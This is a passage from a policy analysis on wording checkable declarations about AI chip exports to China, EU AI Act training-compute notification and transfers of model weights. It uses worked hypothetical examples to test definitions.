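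- whether a buyer or distributor may still take the chips in Hong Kong across to the mainland, which would not be shipping by Nvidia;
- whether Nvidia has cancelled the orders it accepted, or is only holding them;
- whether "to China" covers Chinese companies' data centres abroad;
- what Nvidia still ships without a licence.

The last item involves much larger sums. Reuters reported in October that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, which are less powerful and comply with American export rules. At list price, the cards would cost over $35 billion, almost 15 times the Hopper sales.

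Kress also said that Nvidia's guidance, its sales forecast for investors, included no licensed Hopper products, but this is weak evidence of what the company will do. In August Nvidia assumed no data centre computing revenue from China for the following quarter, and it then sold $2.4 billion of Hopper products there. The forecast wasn't false, because a company that leaves sales out of a forecast can still make them.

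Nvidia's two reported sales figures use slightly different definitions. The figure for the July quarter covers H200 products and customers "based in China", while the October figure covers all licensed Hopper products sold "to China". Part of the apparent growth from under $890 million to $2.4 billion could come from the wider product range. To compare the quarters, a regulator would need the company to use one definition for both or restate the earlier figure.

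A checkable version of the November statement would read: "Since 1 November, Nvidia and its contractors have dispatched no H200 or H20 chips to any address in mainland China, Hong Kong or Macau, or to any company whose ultimate parent is headquartered there. On that date, Nvidia owned [number] chips in Hong Kong, and orders it had accepted for [number] chips remained in force." An inspector could check each part against dispatch records, the stock list and the order book.

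### Customers in China and Chinese customers

In the H200 figures, "China" mostly means where the chips are going, but American export rules also depend on where companies are headquartered. On 31 May 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security published guidance stating that advanced chips need a licence if the recipient or its parent company is headquartered in mainland China or Macau, even when the recipient operates elsewhere (summarised in Liu (2026), *What does Washington’s latest AI chip guidance mean for Chinese tech firms?*).

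The uncertainty had begun a year earlier. In May 2025 the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion rule, a regulation from the last days of the Biden administration that set licensing requirements for AI chips worldwide. According to McGuire, this let overseas subsidiaries of Chinese companies buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which are more advanced than the H200, without a licence. An industry source quoted in Khaleej Times' *US takes step to halt Nvidia AI chip shipments to Chinese firms* (2026) estimated that hundreds of thousands of advanced chips had gone abroad during that year. An anonymous paper about the gap had circulated in Washington, dated two days before the guidance appeared.

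The bureau says it only clarified a requirement in force since 2023, and the lawyers Liu consulted mostly agreed. If so, anyone who sent such chips to a Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary without a licence in early 2026 broke the rules. On McGuire's account, the same shipment was lawful until the guidance closed the gap. Nvidia said the guidance changed nothing for it because Commerce had already imposed the licence requirement on it by letter. The guidance didn't require data centres to stop using chips they already had.

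During that year, a seller could have declared "we have exported no Blackwell chips to China" while sending thousands to Chinese companies in Malaysia. The statement would have been accurate if "China" meant the country's territory.

Suppose an invented seller makes four deliveries in a quarter. The table shows how many chips each test would count as Chinese.

| Delivery | By location of the chips | By parent of the end user | By headquarters of the direct customer |
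|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 to a Chinese company's data centre in Beijing | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 30,000 to that company's subsidiary in Malaysia | 0 | 30,000 | 0 or 30,000 |
| 5,000 to an American carmaker, for its laboratory in Shanghai | 5,000 | 0 | 0 |
| 20,000 to a Taiwanese server maker, for a Chinese company in Shenzhen | 20,000 | 20,000 | 0 |
| Total | 35,000 | 60,000 | 10,000 or 40,000 |

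The seller could report any of these totals as its sales to Chinese customers. The last column has two totals because the subsidiary's headquarters might mean either its own office in Kuala Lumpur or its parent's office in Beijing.

Nvidia's accounts assign revenue to countries by where the direct customer has its headquarters. In its filing for the quarter to 26 July, Nvidia (2026) reported $7.88 billion of revenue from customers headquartered in China, including Hong Kong. That is almost nine times the ceiling on its H200 shipments to China in the same quarter. The revenue figure covers every product Nvidia sells. It would include chips that a Chinese server maker buys for a customer in Europe, but not chips that reach a Chinese company through a Taiwanese server maker. Customers headquartered in Taiwan accounted for another $27 billion, and Nvidia warns that the end customer and the shipping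 destination may be elsewhere.

The problem is large because intermediaries buy so many of the chips. Three direct customers accounted for about 36 percent of Nvidia's revenue in the October quarter. According to Libnanews' *Nvidia*, such buyers may be server builders or integrators whose headquarters don't show where the equipment ends up.

Naming the parent company can also change a political argument. McGuire called it "astonishing" that more than 30 percent of the licensed chips went to companies on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military firms. The committee's figures support that percentage, with 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for BYD adding up to 31 percent of the total. But half of Tencent's chips are AMD products licensed to its subsidiary Orient Power Holdings. Someone who searched the records for only the four listed names would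 miss that entry and get 22 percent. It is also too early to say that the chips "went to" these companies, because the figures count approvals and nobody has published how many chips arrived.

### Testing the five terms

Some of the working definitions of "pending", "on order" and "sold" fit this case better than others. "Shipped" here means the goods have left the seller, and "delivered" means the buyer has taken possession.

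| Term | H200s for China in early November 2026 | What the definition still has to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Pending | Unknown; perhaps well over 1 million | Whose refusal ends a request |
| On order | Unknown; could include most of the chips in Hong Kong | Whether a contract counts when it depends on two governments |
| Shipped | More than 600,000 to Hong Kong or the mainland; perhaps 30,000 to 50,000 to the mainland alone | Which leg of the journey counts |
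| Delivered | Perhaps 30,000 to 50,000 on the mainland; more if buyers' agents took chips in Hong Kong | Where, and by whose signature |
| Sold | Roughly 90,000 to 120,000 | How many units the revenue represents |

The definition of "pending" works worst. Chinese companies had ordered over 2 million H200s by December, but nobody has published how many of those orders they later cancelled. The definition excludes refused requests, but it is unclear who can refuse one. American licence applications covered about 2.5 million more Nvidia and AMD chips than the Commerce Department approved. Some of those chips are no longer pending if a licence denial counts as a refusal, but if only the buyer or seller can refuse, they are all still pending unless one of them has withdrawn. It is also unclear whether orders that Washington licensed and Beijing blocked are still pending. A request should count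 as pending until the buyer or seller cancels it in writing, and the declaration should record separately which government's permission is missing.

A rule that uses the word "shipped" needs to specify which departure counts, because an H200 leaves Taiwan, then the United States, then Hong Kong. It could count departure from the United States under a numbered export filing. If the rule uses "delivered", it also needs to specify where, because a freight company's signature in Hong Kong might complete delivery under the contract without giving a Chinese developer any computing power on the mainland.

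"Sold" is the easiest term to check, because accountants already have tests for when control passes to the buyer, and auditors check the results. But sales alone would be a poor basis for export control. If Nvidia still owns most of the stock in Hong Kong, a report of chips sold would leave out about half a million chips that American law already counts as exported.

The case mainly supports tying words to commercial documents. Each disputed total depends on an event that leaves a numbered record, and most of the confusion comes from people using one verb for several events. Power meters would add little while the chips are in storage, and Tom's Hardware reported that Hong Kong couldn't supply enough electricity to run them. A broad duty not to mislead would help with the November statement, since it would give Nvidia a reason to mention the stockpile. The case also partly supports people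 who want governments to ask for less. Commerce could learn most of what it needs from five unit counts per licence, without publishing prices or contracts: ordered, exported, sold, admitted to the mainland and received.

Commerce could fill in much of that list without Beijing's help. It has the licences, and other American agencies have the export filings and duty receipts. Nvidia has the order book, the invoices and the stock list for Hong Kong. American officials can't get mainland customs entries, so the buyers would have to supply the last two counts. The United States could require the buyers' signed receipts, with serial numbers, as a condition of the next licence. An inspector could then pick 200 serial numbers from Nvidia's dispatch records and ask where each chip is, who owns it and who signed for it.

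## When a training run begins, and what counts towards it

An inspector can use a chip's serial number to ask where it is and who signed for it, but a training run has no such identifier. Engineers can disagree in good faith about when a run began and which calculations belonged to it. Developers' duties under European law depend on both answers. A developer must tell the European Commission about a model whose training compute passes 10^25 FLOP, often before the training has finished.

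### The two-week rule

Article 52 of the AI Act gives the developer at most two weeks to notify the Commission after the model passes the threshold, or after it "becomes known" that the model will pass it.

The article doesn't specify who has to know, or how certainly. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) require fairly little certainty. A developer may have to give notice as soon as it can reasonably foresee that the model is reasonably likely to pass the threshold. It should estimate the total before the main training begins, because it has to plan the run and set chips aside by then anyway. If the estimate is below the threshold, the developer should keep checking it for the rest of the model's life. A developer that never made an estimate would therefore have trouble claiming that it didn't know.

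The notice should give the compute to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10^25, and explain the method. The list doesn't include the planned start date or the location of the chips. Erben and colleagues would add the type and number of chips, the expected utilisation, the shortest and longest likely duration, and a timetable. An inspector could check most of these details against delivery records and later against the logs.

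Under the guidelines, a model's lifecycle begins with the "large pre-training run", though smaller experiments may come before it. Everything the developer later does to the model, or pays somebody else to do, counts as work on the same model. But the guidelines set no minimum size for a "large" run. Suppose a developer trains for two weeks on a tenth of its chips, likes the result, and continues from the saved weights on all its chips. It could date the start of the lifecycle from either point, and a developer that wanted the later date would call the first two weeks an experiment.

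Developers may not have to give notice of some large models. The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that a company uses only for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. But the guidelines treat an internal model as being on the market if the company relies on it for processes that are essential to a product, or that affect people's rights in the EU. A developer could still argue that it need not give notice of an unreleased model that only helps its own researchers.

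### Six points at which a developer might know

Erben and colleagues divide a model's development into six stages and ask what the developer knows at each. The last column of the table below adds the records each stage would normally leave.

| Stage | Time relative to the start of training | What the developer knows | Likely records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure planning | 3 to 12 months before | Rough size of the model, most compute available | Contracts for chips and power |
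| Architectural design | 1 to 3 months before | Design, rough number of parameters, amount of data | Design documents |
| Scaling experiments | 2 to 6 weeks before | A tested design and settings | Logs of small runs |
| Commitment of resources | Days to 2 weeks before | Final configuration, chips reserved | Budget approval, cluster reservation |
| Start of training | Day 0 | How the chips actually perform | First entry in the job log |
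| Completion | Usually 2 to 6 months after the start | The final total | Full log, final weights |

One proposal would have developers notify the regulator when they commit resources to a training run. By then the experiments are over and the developer can estimate the run's compute well. Earlier, during infrastructure planning, a company may not know whether its new cluster will do one large run or several small ones. After the run, the compute figure is exact, but the regulator can no longer act before the developer spends most of the money. The proposal would also require a fuller notice after training and another when the model is final, because nobody can test a model before it exists.

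The commitment stage also suits inspectors, because companies normally need someone's signature to reserve thousands of chips for months. However, the study is inconsistent about when this stage happens. In one place it puts the commitment a few days to two weeks before training, but elsewhere it says developers finalise their compute allocation three to four weeks before.

The difference matters because of the two-week deadline. If a developer commits its chips four weeks before training, the Commission receives the notice at least two weeks before the start. If it commits them five days before, the notice can lawfully arrive on the ninth day of training. A developer that preferred a late notice could delay the signature. A regulator that wants advance warning should set a second deadline tied to the start of training, such as "and in any case before the first job runs".

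### Training that never stops

All six stages rely on training having a beginning and an end. Erben and colleagues warn that developers could be moving towards continuous training, in which they keep updating one model and the compute builds up gradually.

If a model has already used 6.2 × 10^24 FLOP and uses another 5 × 10^23 every month, it passes the European threshold in the eighth month. If the company's board approves a year of updates at once, the forecast total is 1.22 × 10^25, and the company knows on the day of the vote that the model will pass. If the board approves the same updates one month at a time, the company can say that it didn't know until the eighth vote, seven months later.

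Erben and colleagues suggest that a developer should have to give notice when it commits to a programme of training that it projects will pass the threshold "within a defined time-frame", but they don't say how long that should be. If the period were 12 months and developers had to assume that updates would continue at the current rate, both companies would have to give notice in the first month.

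Under the guidelines, a developer can't reset the count by announcing a new model that starts from the old one's weights, because the compute behind those weights carries over. The developer has a better argument for leaving out compute used for updates after release, because the AI Act's introductory text describes the total as computation meant to improve the model "prior to deployment". The guidelines suggest that this later compute does count, since they call for developers to monitor the total throughout the model's life. But they aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

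### Which computation belongs in the total

Suppose a developer has used 7 × 10^24 FLOP for pre-training, 2.5 × 10^24 for reinforcement learning, and 10^24 to generate synthetic data, meaning text written by a model for use in training. The first two items total 9.5 × 10^24, which is below the threshold, but adding the synthetic data brings the total to 1.05 × 10^25, which is above it. The developer therefore has to notify only if the synthetic data counts, even though generating it took less than a tenth of the total compute, well within the 30 percent error that the guidelines allow.

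*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) proposes a much broader count than the Commission or Erben and colleagues do. It would count all the computation a developer uses in developing the final system, because developers can exploit any narrower rule.

| Computation | European Commission | Erben and colleagues | Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
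| Generating synthetic data | Counts, unless the data is publicly accessible | Doesn't count if other models could reuse the data | Counts |
| Training a "teacher" model whose outputs train another model | Doesn't count | Doesn't count | Counts |
| Reinforcement learning | Counts, except for training separate scoring models | Counts, including the model's own attempts | Counts |
| Failed or abandoned runs | Don't count | Don't count | Count |
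| Merged models | All the training behind the combined weights | A shared base once, plus each model's extra training | All the developer's work on them |
| Work by another company | Counts if done on the developer's behalf | Counts if it adds to the same model | Counts if bought, or done by a formal partner |
| Training purely for safety | Counts | Counts | Exempt, if it doesn't make the model more capable |

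The Commission's guidelines exclude the computation used to generate public synthetic data, because it is hard to tell such data from other public text. The invented developer could therefore leave out this computation by putting its dataset online, and report 9.5 × 10^24. The guidelines set no date by which the data has to be public, and they don't treat a developer's own data differently from anyone else's. Casper and colleagues foresaw this problem and suggest that regulators could still count any synthetic data the developer itself released in, for example, the six months before it began work on the model.

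Rejected data causes a similar difficulty. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, the compute used to generate all 100 counts under the guidelines. But compute used for failed data-generation experiments doesn't count if the developer discards the results. Suppose the developer used the 10^24 FLOP to generate ten equal batches and rejected six of them entirely. If those six were failed experiments, only 4 × 10^23 FLOP counts and the total falls to 9.9 × 10^24. If the developer had instead kept the best 40 percent of each batch, the full 10^24 would count.

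Some companies want to drop the compute used to generate synthetic data from the declaration altogether. A submission in the German parliament's lobbying register, *Stellungnahme Gutachten SG2506230035*, argues that this compute has no direct connection to the data that ends up in training. Erben and colleagues have similar doubts, because two equally useful samples can take very different amounts of computation, depending on how many others the developer rejected. They also don't want to favour companies that buy synthetic data over companies that make it. These are reasonable objections to using the figure as a sign of what a model can do, but weaker objections to declaring it, since a job that generates data leaves a log like any other. The AI Act's introductory text also lists synthetic data generation, as Erben and colleagues acknowledge.

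In reinforcement learning, a count that covers only the learning steps can miss most of the computation, because generating the model's attempts at a task may take far more than learning from the results. An extreme case is AlphaGo Zero, the Go program that DeepMind trained by having it play against itself. According to Erben and colleagues, each move took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP to generate and about 10^11 to learn from, so a developer that declared only the learning steps would report about 0.2 percent of the computation. Erben and colleagues count both, because attempts made by one version of a model lose much of their value for training a different one.

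Distillation, which trains a model on a teacher model's outputs, can hide even more compute. Casper and colleagues give the example of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model whose widely quoted $6 million budget left out the cost of training DeepSeek-R1, from which it partly learned. But the broad rule also has odd results, since a small, weak model would exceed the European threshold tenfold if its teacher was trained with 10^26 FLOP.

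The rules also differ when a developer builds one model out of several. Suppose it trains three models separately with 6 × 10^24 FLOP each, then joins them into a system that sends each piece of text to whichever part handles it best. The Commission would count the total, 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Erben and colleagues would count only the largest figure for this kind of combination, 6 × 10^24 FLOP. They admit that a developer could hide computation this way, but they know of no evidence that it is common.

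### An itemised account

Casper and colleagues would require developers to file an itemised report that describes what they did in each activity and why, shows how they calculated the compute, and justifies any estimate or exemption. Suppose the hypothetical developer also abandoned a run after 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP, and generated its synthetic data with its own older model, which had taken 5 × 10^24 FLOP to train. The same account then gives three different totals, shown here in units of 10^24 FLOP.

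| Activity | Compute used | Commission's count | Erben and colleagues' count | Casper and colleagues' count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 7.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Reinforcement learning | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Generating synthetic data | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Abandoned run | 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Training the older model | 5.0 | 0 | 0 | 5.0 |
| Total | 17.0 | 10.5 | 9.5 | 17.0 |

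If the developer declares only a total of 9.5 × 10^24, a regulator can't tell whether the developer is hiding something or using a different rule for what counts. With the full account, the regulator can apply its own rule and change it later without asking for a new declaration. Legislators can require the account without first settling every argument about scope.

A form that asks only for "training compute" would be ambiguous even under the guidelines, which define the term in two ways. One definition is the cumulative total, which determines whether a model poses systemic risk. The other applies to models that don't pose systemic risk and covers only computation that contributes directly to updating the weights, which would normally exclude generating synthetic data.

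Each line of the account should also include job numbers, dates and chip-hours so that regulators don't count the same work more than once. If the developer trains three models on its synthetic data, each model's total correctly includes the 10^24 FLOP used to generate that data. But a verifier who added the three totals to account for the developer's compute would count 3 × 10^24 FLOP for work the chips did once. The extra 2 × 10^24 could conceal an undeclared run. With job numbers, the verifier can count each job once, however many models used its output.

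Tracking computing by technique takes effort and reveals how a company divides its computing between methods. To reduce the burden, Erben and colleagues would let developers skip detailed tracking of techniques that together use less than 20 percent of the total, unless the regulator asks for it. That would be harmless for a model at 5 × 10^25 FLOP. For the invented developer, it could leave out the synthetic data, which is under 10 percent of the total but could decide which side of the threshold the model falls on. The exemption should apply only if counting every small item would leave the model on the same side of the threshold.

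### When another company changes the model

Under the guidelines, a company that fine-tunes somebody else's model becomes responsible for the result if the fine-tuning uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. The Commission set the threshold as a proportion because the same modification takes more compute on a larger model.

The rule leaves a gap just below the threshold. Suppose one company trains a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and publishes the weights, and an unrelated company adds 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP of reinforcement learning. The second company isn't responsible for the model because it added less than a third of the original compute, which would be 3 × 10^24 FLOP, so it doesn't have to give notice. The first company doesn't have to either, because the extra work wasn't done for it. Yet the modified model took 1.15 × 10^25 FLOP in total, which is above the 10^25 threshold.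 The same could happen with any original model trained with between 7.5 × 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP. Erben and colleagues would close the gap by requiring notice once the original training and the later work are reasonably certain to pass the threshold together.

If each company measured the one-third threshold against the model it received, four companies could each add 30 percent in turn and nearly triple the compute without any of them becoming responsible.

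The rule also depends on how much compute was used to train the original model, which its developer may keep secret. If the second company can't find out or estimate that figure, the limit becomes a third of the relevant threshold. For a model with systemic risk, that is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. If the original took 10^26 FLOP, a company that knew this could use ten times as much compute before becoming responsible. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (2025) lists these fallback limits under the one-third rule without explaining that they apply only when the original figure is unknown, so a company relying on the overview could easily use the wrong limit.

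Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) reports that institutions have materially changed open models' capabilities with far less than a third of the original compute. Erben and colleagues cite a small model whose score on a school mathematics test rose from 45 to 68 percent after fine-tuning that used about 2 percent of its original compute. The Commission accepts that few modifications reach a third today and describes the rule as mainly forward-looking. For now the rule identifies only very large modifications, so a declaration that a company "has not become the provider" doesn't show that the model's abilities are unchanged.

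### The American thresholds

The American laws set a higher threshold and have much less to say about counting.

| Rule | Threshold | What counts |
|---|---|---|
| Executive order of 2023, revoked in January 2025 | 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | No list |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 operations | The original training run, later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications |
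| New York's RAISE Act, as first passed in 2025 | 10^26 operations costing over $100 million | No list, but a separate test for distilled models |
| RAISE Act, as amended in 2026 | 10^26 operations | Mostly follows California |

If the invented developer did everything at ten times the scale, its pre-training and reinforcement learning would take 9.5 × 10^25 operations in total, and generating its synthetic data would take another 10^25. California's list doesn't mention synthetic data, so the developer could report a total below the threshold unless the state treated generating the data as part of the "original training run". California's Department of Technology could address this in its first recommendations on updating the law's definitions, which are due by 1 January 2027.

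The American wording is better in one respect, because it covers "integer or floating-point" operations, while the AI Act measures only floating-point ones. Developers can now train some models partly with very simple arithmetic on one-bit weights. Erben and colleagues estimate that this could cut the count for such a model nearly fortyfold, so a regulator would need to know about it when comparing the model with ordinary ones.

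The 2023 order covered planned training as well as training under way. In 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security proposed to implement this by asking companies every quarter about large runs planned for the next six months. The rule never took effect, but a fixed period like this would suit continuous training. The company that adds 5 × 10^23 FLOP a month would have to report after its second monthly update, when the total it expected to reach in six months first passed 10^25 FLOP.

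California's SB 53 also covers a company based on its intentions, applying once the company has begun training a model and intends to use enough compute on it to pass the threshold. An inspector would have to look for evidence of that intention in the same budget approvals and chip reservations that Erben and colleagues rely on.

### Enforcement in Europe so far

The Commission has been able to enforce these rules against developers since 2 August 2026. Its AI Office can demand documents, test models, order corrections and impose fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If a developer fails to notify the Commission, the Commission can on its own initiative classify the model as posing systemic risk.

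The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August, while Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives 24 August. Mondaq describes one set of questions about security, outside evaluations and monitoring. Another set went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published summaries of their training data. A company can be fined for an incorrect or misleading answer, so the EU already applies a version of the broad duty to these replies.

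No dispute over a declared compute total appears to have become public. Developers file their notices through a confidential platform called EU SEND, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, so outsiders wouldn't normally see a dispute begin. The duty to notify applies whether or not a developer has signed the EU's voluntary code of practice. It therefore covers Meta, which hasn't signed, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026).

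Mishcon de Reya's *Article 52* quotes a paragraph that also requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date. Employees and competitors could use the list to spot a missing model. It would be hard to tell from the list's length alone whether it was complete. Erben and colleagues' forecasts of how many models would pass 10^25 FLOP by various dates up to August 2026 ranged from 25 to 2,007.

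Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, describes an open letter to EU leaders from three organisations, supported by two members of the European Parliament and several researchers. The organisations object that the most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations, and they ask the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about compute. Mätzler reports that the AI Office has set up a tool for whistleblowers and another for complaints, which should help with undeclared runs in particular.

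### A start date that an inspector can check

The Commission's starting point, the "large pre-training run", is weak because a developer can change the date by calling early work an experiment. The weights are a better guide because each saved version comes from an earlier one, so an inspector can follow the chain back to the first job. If a developer continued from the weights of a two-week experiment, the run began with that experiment. An experiment whose weights the developer discarded belongs in the itemised account but doesn't set the start date.

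This also works for continuous training, which then has one start date and a series of later approvals. A model merged from several others would take the earliest of their start dates.

The developer controls the job log and could delete its early entries. To make that harder, the developer should give the regulator a digital fingerprint of the first saved weights within a day of saving them. A fingerprint is a short code calculated from a file. It changes if anyone alters the file but doesn't reveal the file's contents. Electricity meter readings, or the cloud provider's bills if the chips are rented, can show whether the cluster was busy before the declared date.

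Notice should be due before the run starts, when somebody signs an approval for computing that would take the model's forecast total over the threshold within 12 months. The start could be defined as follows: "A training run has started when a job first changes weights from which the declared model descends. The evidence is the job's number and time in the cluster's log, the fingerprint of the first weights saved, and the numbered approval that reserved the chips."

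## When a model, or the use of chips, has been transferred

Job logs and fingerprints can show how a developer made a model, but not who has it now. A recipient gets a copy of the weights, and the developer keeps the original.

Suppose an American developer has licensed a copy of its model's weights to a bank in Toronto and put two more copies in its own data centres in Dublin and Singapore. It also sells 3,000 other companies access to the model over the internet, so they can send it questions and get answers back. A regulator asks how many times the developer has transferred the model.

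If a transfer requires a change of ownership, as it does under the UN Register, the number of transfers is 0, because the bank has only a licence. The number is 1 if a transfer means giving a copy to somebody else, and 3 if it means sending a copy across a border. It is 3,001 if a transfer means letting another company use the model, with or without a copy.

### Who holds what afterwards

Six different arrangements can all pass for a transfer.

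| What happens | Who can run the model afterwards | Usual records |
|---|---|---|
| The developer copies the weights to another company | Both companies | Licence agreement, log of the file transfer |
| The developer copies them to its own data centre abroad | The developer, now in two countries | Internal log |
| The developer publishes them | Anyone who downloads them | Public web page, download count |
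| The developer gives access through an interface | Only the developer | Customer accounts, request logs, bills |
| A data centre rents out chips | The customer, which runs its own model on them | Rental contract, usage records |
| Another company trains a new model on the first one's answers (distillation) | The developer has the original, the other company has the new model | Request logs at one company, training data and job logs at the other |

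The main practical difference between giving a customer access to a model and handing over its weights is whether the developer can reverse the decision. The developer can end access by closing the customer's account, and the customer keeps only the answers it already has. After handing over the weights, the developer can only ask the customer to delete them, and can't be sure that the customer has. Publishing the weights is even harder to reverse, because the developer can take down the web page but can't find all the copies.

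A Chinese developer that trains a model on rented chips in Malaysia can download the weights to Beijing when it finishes. The data centre's owner could truthfully declare that it has exported no chips and no model, because the chips never moved and it never owned the model.

### The American control on weights

American officials distinguished between transferring a copy of software and giving access to it long before they regulated AI models. Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains that the Bureau of Industry and Security has long treated offering software for download abroad as an export. But the Bureau advised companies that letting foreigners use software on an American server was not an export, provided they couldn't download it or otherwise receive the code. It took a similar view of renting out computing capacity in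 2009 and confirmed it in 2014.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) applied the same distinction to AI. It created an export category, ECCN 4E091, for the unpublished weights of the most advanced models. Sending those weights to any country would have required a licence unless an exception applied. The rule put no new restrictions on published weights or on access to a model through an interface. The bureau treated unpublished weights so strictly because a thief could copy them and send them anywhere in the world instantly.

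The control also covered a company's own copies abroad. If the invented developer's model had been in the category, the copies in Toronto, Dublin and Singapore would all have been exports. An exception for companies in 18 allied and partner countries could have covered Canada and Ireland, but Singapore wasn't on the list. Serving the 3,000 customers would not have counted as an export.

No developer ever had to comply, because the control was part of the AI Diffusion rule, which the Commerce Department declined to enforce. In November 2026 the department formally removed the export-control category for model weights, along with a companion rule on foreign-made products, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). Other American export restrictions, such as those on military users, may still apply to a particular recipient.

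### Weights trained on exported chips

The January 2026 rule on H200-class chips addresses model weights through requirements on the chips' seller. Besides the conditions on American supply, the seller must verify that certain users of the chips "will not transfer model weights trained on the AI commodities" to undisclosed end users, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security.

The clause applies only if the buyer or end user rents out computing power. It doesn't cover a Chinese company that uses all its H200s for its own models, so the seller doesn't have to verify where those models go.

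The wording also leaves unclear what permission a transfer needs. It rules out transfers to any end user "not previously disclosed on the license or without authorization from BIS". This could mean that every recipient needs both disclosure and authorisation, or that either is enough. A Chinese cloud company that named a customer on the licence, and then gave that customer model weights without asking BIS, would comply only on the second reading.

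Publishing weights is a harder case. If a cloud company's tenant trains a model on H200s and posts the weights online, thousands of people who were never disclosed will download them. Each download looks like a transfer, but the tenant could argue that it put a file on a website and transferred nothing to any particular end user. A developer might train a model mostly on Chinese chips and use H200s only for the last week. The clause doesn't specify how much of the training must run on the exported chips for the weights to count as "trained on" them.

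Under a neighbouring clause, the same users must not give military users and certain other restricted parties remote access to "any algorithm trained on" the chips. So a Chinese cloud company may let an ordinary customer that isn't on the licence query a model, but may not give that customer the weights. The distinction is sensible, but the American seller has to verify both promises, which concern what its customer's customers will do later.

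Under the EU's AI Act, by contrast, a developer's duties depend on whether it has placed the model on the EU market, which means supplying it there for the first time for distribution or use in the course of business, even free of charge. According to the Act's introductory text, a developer can do this through an interface, a download or a physical copy. The hypothetical developer places its model on the market when it first sells access to a European customer, regardless of the copy in Toronto. Regulators therefore cannot infer from a declaration that a model "is not on the EU market" how many copies exist elsewhere.

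### Renting chips to Chinese companies

American rules stopped Chinese companies from buying the most advanced chips, but apparently not from renting them. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the top chip importers as data centres there served customers in China.

Under the November 2026 rule, a company needs a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced chips if it knows they are going to a data centre that gives Chinese companies access to more than 12 million TPP. The same applies if the data centre gives that access to companies from Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. "Knowledge" includes being aware of a high probability that the chips are going to such a data centre (Jones Day, *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power*,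 2026).

The rule's definition of "transfer" includes giving another company the use of chips that stay where they are. Suppose a Malaysian data centre bought 2,000 H200s lawfully and rented them to local banks. In June it gives a Chinese company the use of 1,000 of them. The chips stay in the same racks with the same owner, but the bureau treats the change of use as a "transfer (in-country)", which needs a licence. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) adds that the requirement applies to whoever has the chips, even if that company took no part in the original export. An operator that didn't know the legal definition could therefore honestly but wrongly declare that it had transferred no chips.

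The bureau may not have the authority to define "transfer" this broadly. WilmerHale points out that the bureau supported a bill to give it power over remote access, apparently because it thought it needed new legislation, and that Congress has not passed the bill. Declarations should therefore record who can use how many chips, not just whether a "transfer" has occurred, so that they would still be useful if a court narrowed the definition.

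### Counting to 12 million

A chip's TPP is its peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. The H200 can do about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8, or 15,832. Nvidia also advertises a speed twice as high, which relies on skipping zeros in the data. That speed would give a TPP of about 31,700, but the January rule lists the H200 as an example of a chip with a TPP below 21,000, so the lower speed must be the right one.

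At 15,832 TPP each, 758 H200s are enough to exceed the TPP threshold. At 40 percent utilisation, they would need a little over a year to reach the EU's training threshold of 10^25 FLOP. The TPP threshold is therefore low for a rule about training the most advanced models, though the bureau also wants to restrict running them. The abandoned 2025 rule would have let one recipient obtain 26.9 million TPP a year without an individual licence, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025). That is about 1,700 H200s.

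The arithmetic is easy once somebody has decided which chips to add together.

| Arrangement (all H200s) | TPP available to Chinese companies | Above 12 million? |
|---|---|---|
| One tenant with 750 chips | 11.9 million | No |
| Two unrelated tenants with 500 chips each | 7.9 million each, 15.8 million together | Unclear |
| One tenant with 400 chips at each of two sites | 6.3 million per site, 12.7 million together | Yes, if the sites are linked |
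| One tenant that can use 2,000 chips for an hour a day | 31.7 million during that hour, 1.3 million on average | Yes, if the rule counts chips and not hours |

Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer find that the rule doesn't make clear whether to combine separate Chinese customers. It is clearer about linked sites. Data centres are linked if their networks let them share resources, balance workloads and replicate data "as a unified whole", as quoted by Legal 500. An operator could still declare truthfully that neither of its sites exceeds the threshold, so the form should require the total across all connected sites. The definition adds up the TPP of chips, which suggests that chips count in full even for the tenant who uses them one hour a day. An operator that prefers to declare the average should also have to disclose the peak.

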